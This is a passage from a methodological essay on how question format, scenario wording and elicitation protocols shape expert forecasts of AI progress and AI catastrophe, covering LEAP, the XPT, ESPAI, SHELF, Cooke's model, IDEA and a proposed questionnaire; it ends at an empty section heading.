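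Splitting an event into steps that must all happen also tends to lower the total, because forecasters multiply the probabilities of steps but add those of alternatives. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the case for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. The product is about 5%.

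Small errors in the individual steps can change the result a lot. Raising the probability of each of the first five steps by ten percentage points would bring the result to 12%. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for giving every step a moderate probability while forgetting that if the early steps come true, the later ones are more likely. Carlsmith discussed this problem and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. A questioner can push the estimate down by asking about the steps of one path, or up by asking about many paths.

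### Three scenarios for 2030

In LEAP, the scenarios were part of the question. The panel's first wave, in 2025, described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. To count, an AI system had to do a task about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give the average expert's figures for slow and rapid progress, and moderate progress gets the remainder:

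| Scenario | Freelance software jobs AI can do | Household robots | Average expert's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | 28% |
| Moderate | Almost all that take up to five days | Do the dishes as fast as people | 49% |
| Rapid | All of them, better than any freelancer | Help in any home in the world | 23% |

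Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario was extremely optimistic and amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something close to it. Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000, and noted that the forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Respondents had no way to say that AI would make almost no progress. Bouchard worried that they would treat the slow scenario as the minimum and anchor their forecasts too high.

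Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question in a personal capacity. It asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so someone who expected AI to stagnate could still choose "slow", and Murphy thought the panel could understand this. Other questions in the survey allowed for much less progress, and a longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring. Murphy added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The first version of the report described "slow" as a plateau close to current levels, while Bouchard had read the same few paragraphs as describing near-AGI.

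Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that he saw no sign of a strong effect in the answers, because experts who found the slow scenario so demanding would presumably have given it more than 28%. Bouchard replied that a high figure for "slow" could equally have been taken as proof that the wording had not swayed respondents, and that only a second version of the question could settle the matter.

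Bouchard is right about this. Adding a fourth scenario in which AI stagnates, the most obvious test, would change both the range of scenarios and the number of options. The number matters because people tend to spread their answers evenly over however many options they see. A better test would give a random half of the panel three scenarios, the slowest being stagnation. If that half also gave lower forecasts than the other half on separate questions, such as the length of software tasks AI will manage by 2030, the scenarios would have changed how much progress people expected. Murphy says that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the institute will publish more about them.

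A later survey offers weak evidence that the numbers shown to respondents don't completely determine their answers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenarios and showed respondents the earlier panel's average for slow progress, about 30%, before they answered. Economists still gave slow progress 38.6% on average. But the survey had no group that answered without seeing the earlier figures, so the economists' estimates might have been even higher without them.

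AI has since progressed quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the record rose from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. By December, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

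So the slow scenario was not too ambitious as a lower limit for software. The wording may still have affected the forecasts experts gave in 2025, because an anchor can make forecasts more accurate as well as less accurate. If the experts had started from a scenario of stagnation, they might have given lower forecasts and been more wrong.

The dispute matters less for estimates of catastrophe than for forecasts of AI progress. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 under different progress scenarios. The median estimate was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. With these estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise the overall risk by only 0.4 percentage points.

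### Twenty-three percent of what?

Another problem with the three scenarios was that the report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists, at the end of 2030, would look back and choose "rapid". Bouchard also noticed this, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, by the blogger titotal (2025), works through it in detail.

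Imagine an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel will make mistakes: if progress is rapid, there is a 10% chance that the panel won't choose "rapid", and if it isn't, there is a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

(23% × 90%) + (77% × 20%) = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%

This is still a probability, whereas LEAP asked for a share of people. Suppose the expert thinks 85% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. The expert has to give one number, and the best choice depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, as titotal says it did in LEAP, the expert should give the weighted average, which is 35%. If the penalty equals the size of the error, the expert should give the more likely outcome, which is 20%.

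| Question | Answer from an expert who believes 23% |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% or 20%, depending on the scoring |

If an expert with the same doubts about the panel gave a 23% chance that it would choose "rapid", their own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. If they instead expected the panel to be wrong 10% of the time, whether or not progress was rapid, their probability would be about 16%. The published 23% could therefore reflect quite different beliefs about rapid progress.

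Few respondents probably did such calculations. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and titotal suspects that many people had forgotten the exact question by the end and gave the probability of each scenario instead. David Mathers, a forecaster who took part, admitted that he had misunderstood the question. If most people made this mistake, the original report may have interpreted the 23% figure correctly by accident, but nobody can tell how many people made it.

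The institute corrected the text by early December 2025. In the new version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Karger defended the format by arguing that researchers can eventually score a forecast of what a panel will say, while people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Karger added that the report's five main findings are based on many other questions. Both points are fair, but being able to score a question doesn't help much in learning what experts believe if they misread the question.

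By the eighth wave, the institute was asking about AGI more clearly. It explicitly asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. This estimate still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

### An evening at Harvard

Outside surveys, people usually encounter scenarios as part of an argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

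Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, with each range counted at its midpoint, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

People who knew less about the subject changed their forecasts more. Nine of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it gave a higher range afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower range and none gave a higher one. Newcomers may be learning about routes to disaster that experts already know. A vivid story may also have the most influence on people who have little other information.

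The study had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on another topic or a talk arguing that AI is safe. Random wavering between ranges would move about as many people down as up, so it doesn't explain why 29 people moved up and six moved down. But people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. Spending an hour thinking about extinction might also raise estimates, whatever the speaker argues. Forty people who answered the first survey have no matching answer in the second. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip it, the 89 matched answers would exaggerate the effect.

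The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Neither the 50% before the talk nor the 70% after it represents the public or the field, and we can't infer from the size of the shift how far the same talk would move a sceptical audience. The paper treats people's increased confidence as further evidence that they had updated their beliefs. They probably had, but a story that makes disaster easy to picture would also raise confidence, whether or not its arguments were sound.

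Random assignment solves the first of these problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three randomized experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in all. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. So reading about AI risk can change attitudes, at least among the public.

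A headline doesn't lay out the steps to disaster, though, and concern isn't a probability estimate. To test how a detailed scenario affects forecasts, researchers could randomly assign people to read a long story in which AI destroys humanity, an equally long one in which AI turns out well, or one about something else. They would then ask everyone to estimate the chance of extinction, both right away and a month later. If the first group's estimates had fallen back by then, the story had probably only made disaster easier to picture for a while. If the estimates had stayed high, and readers could name the step in the story that changed their minds, they would more likely have learned something from it.

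## How can the question be asked so that the format matters less?

Analysts who study reactor accidents, volcanoes and invasive species also rely on expert estimates when data are scarce. They have spent decades trying to make those estimates less sensitive to how the questions are asked, using protocols, which are fixed procedures for choosing experts, questioning them and combining their answers. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for use in healthcare, including the Sheffield framework, Cooke's classical model and IDEA. These three contain ideas that an AI survey could borrow, but they work best for quantities that somebody will eventually measure.

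### Sheffield: one curve for the whole group

Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) for small groups of experts who meet with a trained facilitator. Suppose a health agency wants to know how many people a new strain of bacteria will infect next year. The session goes roughly like this:

1. The facilitator hands out a summary of the evidence and trains the experts in judging probabilities.
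2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible numbers, then a median, then the quartiles (the numbers that the true figure has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below).
3. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and shows the group all the curves.
4. The experts discuss why their curves differ.
5. They agree on the curve that a rational, impartial observer might draw after listening to them. The facilitator shows them what it implies, and they adjust it until they accept it.

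People who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it, which makes their ranges too narrow. Asking for the extremes first should reduce this anchoring, and collecting answers privately stops the most senior person from anchoring everyone else. Psychological research supports these individual steps, but there is much less evidence that the whole procedure produces more accurate answers, partly because agencies tend to use it when they have nothing to check the answers against.

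For rare events, the estimate depends heavily on which curve the facilitator fits to the expert's answers. Suppose an expert gives a median of 50 and quartiles of 40 and 60. With a normal curve, the chance of a number above 110 is about 1 in 39,000. With a Student's t curve with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, the chance is about 1 in 100. Both curves match the expert's median and quartiles, so the 400-fold difference comes from the choice of curve. The expert can reject a curve whose tail looks wrong, but only if they have a view about the tail.

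The agreement in the last step is also hard to imagine for AI. The institute's adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20% and 0.12% after dozens of hours of discussion. A facilitator could perhaps have got the 22 participants to accept a figure in between, but almost none of them would have believed it.

### Cooke: a test before the vote

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology, thought experts should earn their influence. The analyst gives them around ten test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives the values that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They then answer the questions the analyst really cares about in the same way, and the analyst averages their answers using these weights:

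weight = calibration score × information score

The calibration score measures how well an expert's percentages match the results. About nine of the ten true answers should fall between the expert's 5% and 95% values. If only five do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 600 such tests. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't score well just by giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

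The method targets overconfidence and the habit of trusting whoever is most eminent. In 2008, Robert Clemen objected that researchers made it look better than it was by testing the experts' weights on the same questions they had used to set them. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. The weighted answers beat a simple average in most of the studies.

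Test questions can't do the same for very small probabilities. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening. There is a 90% chance that none will, and then an expert who gave each a 1-in-a-million chance will look slightly better than one who gave the correct 1%. Telling the two experts apart reliably would take hundreds of events. It's also unclear which test questions are similar enough to an AI catastrophe to count.

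The best candidates so far are the XPT's 38 near-term questions, but superforecasters and experts scored about equally on them, so weights based on their scores would favour neither group. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups also underestimated AI progress.

### IDEA: two private answers and a discussion

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. A varied group of experts investigates a question, and each privately gives a first estimate. They see how their answers compare, then discuss them with a facilitator. They don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant for sharing evidence and finding out whether they understood the question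 in the same way. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

Experts asked for the probability of an event give three numbers in this order: the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and their best guess. The order matters for the same reason as in SHELF. Hemming and colleagues chose words like "plausible" and "realistic" to discourage people from answering 0% and 100%, a range that contains the probability of any event.

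IDEA also addresses the kind of anchoring found in AI surveys. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts may anchor on numbers in background material, even irrelevant ones, and recommend withholding such material until after the first round. Under IDEA, XPT participants would have seen the list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk only after everyone had given their own. This would help less with AI researchers who already know the published estimates.

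Researchers have tested IDEA as a whole more thoroughly than SHELF. They refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011, where letting people discuss and revise their forecasts improved accuracy. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, then checked the predictions against the outcomes. A group's pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of its individual members.

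None of this shows that IDEA works for tiny probabilities. An expert who says "lowest 0%, highest 1%, best guess 0.1%" has left open everything from impossible to 1 in 100. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies where possible, such as 10 out of 100, because people find them less ambiguous. But the studies of forensic clinicians showed that frequencies have format effects too.

The protocol can also take two weeks to four months to prepare, and questioning a single group takes another two to six weeks. ESPAI couldn't do this with 2,778 researchers, but it could use the three-part question. Asking that question online may not make the answers much less accurate. In *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, Cruickshank (2018) questioned students about things like basketball attendance and the day's high temperature, some in face-to-face interviews and some through an interactive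 website. Cruickshank had expected the interviews to produce more accurate answers, but found no significant difference where the two were directly comparable.

### What a food safety regulator does

The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) 2014 guidance is a common reference for eliciting expert judgment. It describes the Sheffield method, Cooke's method and the Delphi method, which the MIT study also used. Under the guidance, one group defines the problem, another chooses the experts and the method, and a third questions the experts. Everyone has to document what they did. If AI surveys followed this practice, someone other than the survey's designers would check the wording before any respondent saw it.

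EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty includes a scale that attaches words to ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 10% to 33%, "extremely unlikely" means 1% to 5%, and the lowest category, "almost impossible", means anything up to 1%. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI and the graduates' 1 in 30 million are both "almost impossible" on this scale, although the first is more than 100,000 times the second. Such a coarse scale is sensible if a regulator would treat all risks below 1% alike, but most of the argument about a catastrophe that could kill 800 million people is over probabilities in that range.

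### Below one percent

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's plan for future work, describes an argument that makes small probabilities an urgent topic. Some advocates of the precautionary principle say that if forecasters can't tell a 1-in-100,000 risk from a 1-in-100-million risk, governments should treat a forecast of the smaller risk as if it were the larger one. One reader replied that the errors are probably mostly overestimates, because people rarely think about 1-in-100-million events and so are more likely to report a far smaller risk as 1 in 100,000 than to make the opposite mistake.

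The same reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. Respondents would say whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrow it down. This shows the differences between small probabilities without requiring anyone to know how often lightning kills people. But the list of ranges can influence the answer, because someone with no idea may choose a range near the middle. The middle range is 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 if the list stops at 1 in 1,000, but a thousand times lower if it stops at 1 in a billion.

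Another approach is to magnify the bottom of the scale. In 2000, Steven Woloshin and colleagues tested a line from 0 to 100% with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the part below 1%, which they marked in powers of ten. They asked 100 veterans and family members, and 107 university staff and students, to judge six events on this scale, on two ordinary lines and in a "1 in x" format. The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 on the magnified one. Answers about likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, didn't change.

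The "1 in x" format did worst on every measure, including how well people's numbers matched their own rankings of the events and how closely they repeated their answers two weeks later. This weakens the case for preferring the graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million to their estimate of 2%, because the lower estimate came from a format of this kind.

One risk of the magnifier scale is that it may lower all estimates. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, found that it lowered them for likely events as well as unlikely ones. Among 222 patients with high blood pressure, those who used the magnifier scale gave themselves a lower chance of a heart attack or stroke than those who used a standard scale. In the earlier study, the scale may not have lowered estimates for catching a cold because people know from experience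 that colds are common.

In one experiment by Gurmankin and colleagues, with 463 students, the scale made no difference for those who were given the actual risk figures. So the scale seems to matter most when people don't have such figures, as with AI. A magnified scale works well only for events that everyone already knows are rare.

### Longer and longer runs of heads

Morris describes a method from psychophysics, the study of how people judge things like brightness and weight. The researcher names a comparison event, such as being struck by lightning, and asks whether the risk in question is higher or lower, instead of asking for a number. This would suit people like Fischhoff and MacGregor's participants, who agreed much more about the ranking of diseases than about the numbers.

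The comparison events need to cover the whole range, or people who think the risk is negligible will pick the last one, as some of the institute's respondents did. Familiar hazards also bring images to mind. A fair coin avoids that problem, and its probabilities are exact. The chance of three heads in a row is 1 in 8. For seven it is 1 in 128, for ten 1 in 1,024, for 13 about 1 in 8,000, for 17 about 1 in 130,000, for 20 about 1 in a million and for 23 about 1 in 8 million. Those seven runs divide the scale into eight parts. A survey can place someone's answer in one of them with three questions, by starting with the middle run and halving the remaining range each time.

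The first run of heads people see could still anchor their estimates. The survey should therefore randomize which run each person sees first and check whether those who start with 23 heads give lower final estimates than those who start with three. Nobody appears to have tried this for AI risk.

### Splitting the event into steps

A survey can ask people for several larger probabilities and multiply them, instead of asking them to judge one tiny probability. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend diagrams of conditional questions for this reason, and because they show which causes a forecaster has in mind. Someone might give a 50% chance that AI capable of killing a tenth of humanity will exist by 2050, a 20% chance that something then triggers an attack or accident on that scale, and a 10% chance that defences fail. The product is a 1%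 chance of catastrophe.

When forecasters split a question into steps and multiply the probabilities, each extra step lowers the product, so someone who answers "60%" whenever they are unsure will reach 22% after three steps and 3% after seven. A reader of the institute's plan expected splitting to lower extinction estimates a great deal. The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, or the death of 99.99994% of people. The reader guessed that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% to 99.99%, and suggested separate questions about the stages in between. The lower estimates would be better if forecasters currently overlook how hard the last stage is, but worse if splitting the question made them underestimate how much the earlier stages raise the probability of the last.

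Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, discuss the finding that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of every path to it. The original explanation was that a series of low numbers makes people think of reasons why the outcome won't happen. Ingendahl and colleagues tested whether people simply misread the numbers. Under either explanation, the effect is the opposite of naming several routes without numbers, which usually raises estimates. A survey that splits an event into routes should therefore ask a random half of its respondents for the total directly, so that the effect of splitting can be measured.

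### Showing people what they have said

The reader who proposed starting with the order of magnitude also proposed a sense-check. If someone gives a 1% chance of a biological catastrophe and a 0.8% chance of a natural pandemic causing one, the survey would ask whether they meant to attribute 80% of the biological risk to nature. Karger and colleagues recommend similar checks for tiny probabilities, because researchers can test answers for consistency even when they can't test them for accuracy. For example, the probability of war in the next three years should not be lower than the probability of war in any one of those years.

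A respondent may also not notice what a single answer implies. For example, a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050 is about a 1-in-1,200 chance each year, if spread evenly over the 24 years from the end of 2026. It also implies that an average person has at least a 1-in-500 chance of dying in the catastrophe, 600 times the lifetime chance of dying by lightning.

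The designer has to choose which of these to show, and the choice can push estimates either way. The comparison with lightning may make 2% look absurdly high. A reminder that 2% means an expected 16 million deaths may make people feel they should take the risk more seriously, though it is no evidence of how probable the risk is. Notation can also change how large a risk seems. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, report that people in earlier studies judged a risk of "1 in 200" to be greater than the equal risk of "5 in 1,000". Savadori (2025) ran ten experiments on two possible explanations and describes the cause as still elusive. The safest feedback is probably to tell respondents that two of their answers conflict, without suggesting which one to change.

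### Worlds with known probabilities

Researchers can find out which of these methods gives the most accurate answers only when they know the right answers, as they do for deaths by lightning and for simulated worlds. For example, a researcher could write a computer model of a planet where a disease gets out of control in one year out of 10,000. Forecasters could study the model and estimate that chance in each format, and the researcher could compare their errors.

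In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed training forecasters in simulated worlds, including some systems that stay close to their long-term trend and others where change feeds on itself. In 2023, the institute planned to use these worlds for testing too. It would pay top forecasters to estimate very small probabilities, then check whether their answers contradicted each other and how close they came to the truth.

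The scoring rule matters a lot in such a test. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, ln(f), which is zero at best and more negative for worse forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
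|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.96 | 0.0002 | −4.6 | −0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 2.00 | almost 0 | −13.8 | −0.000001 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster has almost no reason to care whether they say 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. If the event happens, the log score makes the loss for saying 1 in a million three times as large as the loss for saying 1 in 100. A forecaster who said the event was impossible would get a score of minus infinity, which no other forecasts could offset.

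In the 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said he hoped to move in stages from the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on events with known rates to harder cases. One example was a random person's chance of being killed by lightning 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the rate. The institute's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum up to November 2025 include no results from this experiment or from simulated worlds, though it may have published them elsewhere.

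Even if a question format helps people in a world whose rules they can study, it might not help them with AI, where people disagree about the rules. Karger and colleagues note that a century of research has shown how badly skills transfer from one subject to another.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say, because nobody can pay them in 2027 for being right about 2050. The organiser randomly divides accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organiser can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about an engineered pandemic 25 years away.

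The idea is that the best way to predict the answer of a careful, well-informed team is to work out the true one. In an experiment Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, 1,500 members of the public answered questions whose answers would soon be known. A third had no financial incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for matching the predictions of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. So the method can make people try harder, at least on short-range questions.

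The method depends heavily on whose answers people are predicting. In Karger's example, someone asked to predict what a random person in New York thinks about a complicated subject might well say 50%, whatever they believed themselves. Even when everyone is an expert, two teams that expect each other to say 5% both do best by saying 5%, whether or not that figure is accurate. Karger and colleagues say the organiser has to prevent collusion and lazy guessing, and they regard the results as an imperfect substitute for real outcomes.

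Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will answer, also can't remove a format effect. Suppose a percentage format leads most forecasters to answer 3%, when they would have said 0.01% in another format. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.01% will still earn the most by predicting 3%. In the XPT, participants predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers for money, and also gave their own beliefs without a reward. The organisers mainly reported the unrewarded beliefs.

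### A question sequence for one catastrophe

The following questionnaire combines the more promising methods. It asks about a single event, and the computer makes all the random choices.

1. Everyone reads: "In this survey, *the catastrophe* means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a period of five years or less, ending by 31 December 2050. AI is the cause if most of those people would not have died without it, whether an AI system acted on its own or people used it." They then read four short stories and say which of them count.
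2. "What is the lowest plausible chance of the catastrophe? What is the highest? What is your best guess?" A random third answer in percentages with as many decimals as they like, a third in the 1-in-X format, and a third by picking an order of magnitude and then a number. All three formats have a box for "impossible". Half of each group also see a list of reference events running from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million.
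3. "Is the catastrophe more or less likely than a fair coin landing heads this many times in a row?" The survey starts with a random run from the seven above, prints its probability, and moves up or down until it has found the two runs on either side of the person's answer.
4. "Think of the five years up to 2050 in which AI causes the most deaths. Name a number of deaths so high that you see only a 1% chance of a higher one. You can answer zero."
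5. A random half answer four more questions. How likely is it that AI capable of causing the catastrophe will exist in time? If it does, how likely is it that an attack or accident on that scale will begin? If one begins, how likely are defences to fail? How likely is the catastrophe to happen in some way these questions leave out?
6. A random half see a list of any answers that conflict, all in the same notation, with the words: "These can't all be right. We don't know which of them is closest to what you believe."
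7. Everyone, including those who saw no list, can change their best guess. The researchers keep both versions.
8. A month later, everyone gives a best guess again, in a different format and with no reference events.

Step 2 extends the two-by-two design for separating the effect of the XPT follow-up's answer format from that of its list of rare events. If as many people took part as in the 2023 ESPAI, each of Step 2's six groups would have 463 members.

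Step 4 uses the fixed-probabilities format, which works badly when people have to name a year for something that may never happen, but works better with deaths because everyone can name a number, even if it's zero. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so anyone who names a figure below that should give the catastrophe a chance of 1% or less.

Imagine a researcher whose best guess in step 2 is 3%. In step 3, they say the catastrophe is less likely than seven heads in a row but more likely than ten, which puts it between about 0.1% and 0.8%. In step 4, they name 50 million deaths. In step 6, they would see that 3% conflicts with both answers. They might lower it to 0.5%, or keep it at 3% if they decide they had underestimated how unlikely seven heads in a row is.

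If the gap between the formats shrinks from a factor of 1,000 in step 2 to a factor of three in step 7, the final answers depend much less on the format than the first ones did. They could still be wrong, because everyone has seen the coins by then, and a shared anchor would also bring the groups together. Comparing people who started with different runs would show how much the anchor affects their answers. The people who saw no list in step 6 show how much answers change just because the survey asks again, which nobody could tell from the XPT follow-up.

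Researchers have tried some of these steps in other settings, but apparently never the whole sequence:

| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Stories that check understanding | A proposal here. IDEA uses discussion for the same purpose |
| Lowest, highest, best guess | Used in IDEA's forecasting tests, but not shown to work for tiny probabilities |
| Random formats and reference events | Tested on ordinary hazards, not in this combination for AI |
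| Order of magnitude first | A proposal |
| Comparison with runs of heads | A proposal, although the institute said in 2023 that it was testing new methods for tiny probabilities |
| Deaths at a fixed probability | Zhu and colleagues found that the format gives consistent results for ordinary quantities, though it confused some people |
| Conditional steps | Forecasters have used them for AI, without a random comparison group |
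| List of conflicting answers | A proposal |
| Chance to revise | Tested in IDEA, where people revise after a discussion |
| New format a month later | Woloshin and colleagues repeated the same formats after two weeks, for everyday events |

The last step matters most for the dispute over the graduates' answers. If people who wrote 1 in a million in December write 2% when the percentage box returns in January, the December questionnaire changed their answers only briefly. If they write 0.0001%, the same probability as before, they have probably kept their December view.

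## How should answers from different formats be combined and reported?

Even a careful questionnaire produces answers that disagree, partly because respondents differ and partly because question formats differ. Most readers will see only one or two figures, so someone has to combine the answers or choose between them. This problem has arisen in ESPAI since 2016 because the survey uses two formats to ask for forecasts of AI progress.

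### From three points to a curve

Researchers can't directly average one person's probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years from now with the years another person gives for 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Grace and colleagues therefore turn each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every future year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100%. Two numbers define each curve, one for its shape and one for its stretch along the time axis, and a computer searches for the pair that minimizes the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. The researchers then average the curves year by year, so the combined forecast for 2047 is the mean of everyone's probabilities for that year. They give the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats equal weight.

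A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually misses the third. The miss is small for typical answers. The median answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. A gamma curve through the first two points gives about an 88% chance by 50 years.

Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fitted curves were extremely poor fits, always at the 10% or 90% point. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Such errors occur because the fitting rule treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at every probability. Going from 50% to 55% hardly changes a forecast, but going from 94% to 99% cuts the chance that the event hasn't happened by a factor of six.

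Adamczewski refitted the answers with a rule that penalizes misses near 0 and 100% more heavily, then with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The average barely changed either time. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand it. The gamma curves therefore seem good enough for summarizing the group, but they represent some individuals' beliefs poorly.

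The equal weights matter much more. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years ahead in one format and 34 in the other, so using only one format would give 2040 or 2057 instead of the published 2047. Keeping the same weights in every survey at least makes the trend meaningful, provided the format effect stays about the same size.

### One forecast for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski also combines the answers about every task (HLMI) with those about every occupation (FAOL), giving each question equal weight, and takes the median of the curves where Grace and colleagues take the mean:

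| Forecast | Pooling rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's 50% date for FAOL is slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

The combined 80% date is earlier than both of the dates it replaces. Averaging the first two forecasts could not do that, so the switch from mean to median must be the cause. A minority of respondents think full automation is centuries away, if it ever comes, and their answers keep the mean below 80% for a very long time. They affect the median much less, because it depends only on how many people are below a given probability, not how far below. In the near term, a few people with very high probabilities raise the mean but hardly affect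 the median. The median curve therefore starts later and climbs faster, which makes the forecast look more certain.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the individual probabilities form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. A mean of around 50% would match almost nobody's estimate, and the median could jump from one cluster to the other if a few people changed their minds.

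The case for a single forecast is that readers will remember only one date anyway, and separate dates let them pick the one they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the earlier, task-based date, so their readers wouldn't have learned that a similar question produced a date 69 years later. The seventh gave both. This is a small sample, and writers may have copied the date that comes first in the paper's abstract.

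A combined date of 2073 would hide the disagreement between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. Adamczewski argues that Grace and colleagues already merge the two timing formats, so they can't object to merging in principle. But both timing formats concern the same event, while the questions about tasks and occupations may concern different ones. Printing the combined date next to the two separate dates would keep the disagreement visible and make selective quotation harder.

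### Three ways to pool probabilities

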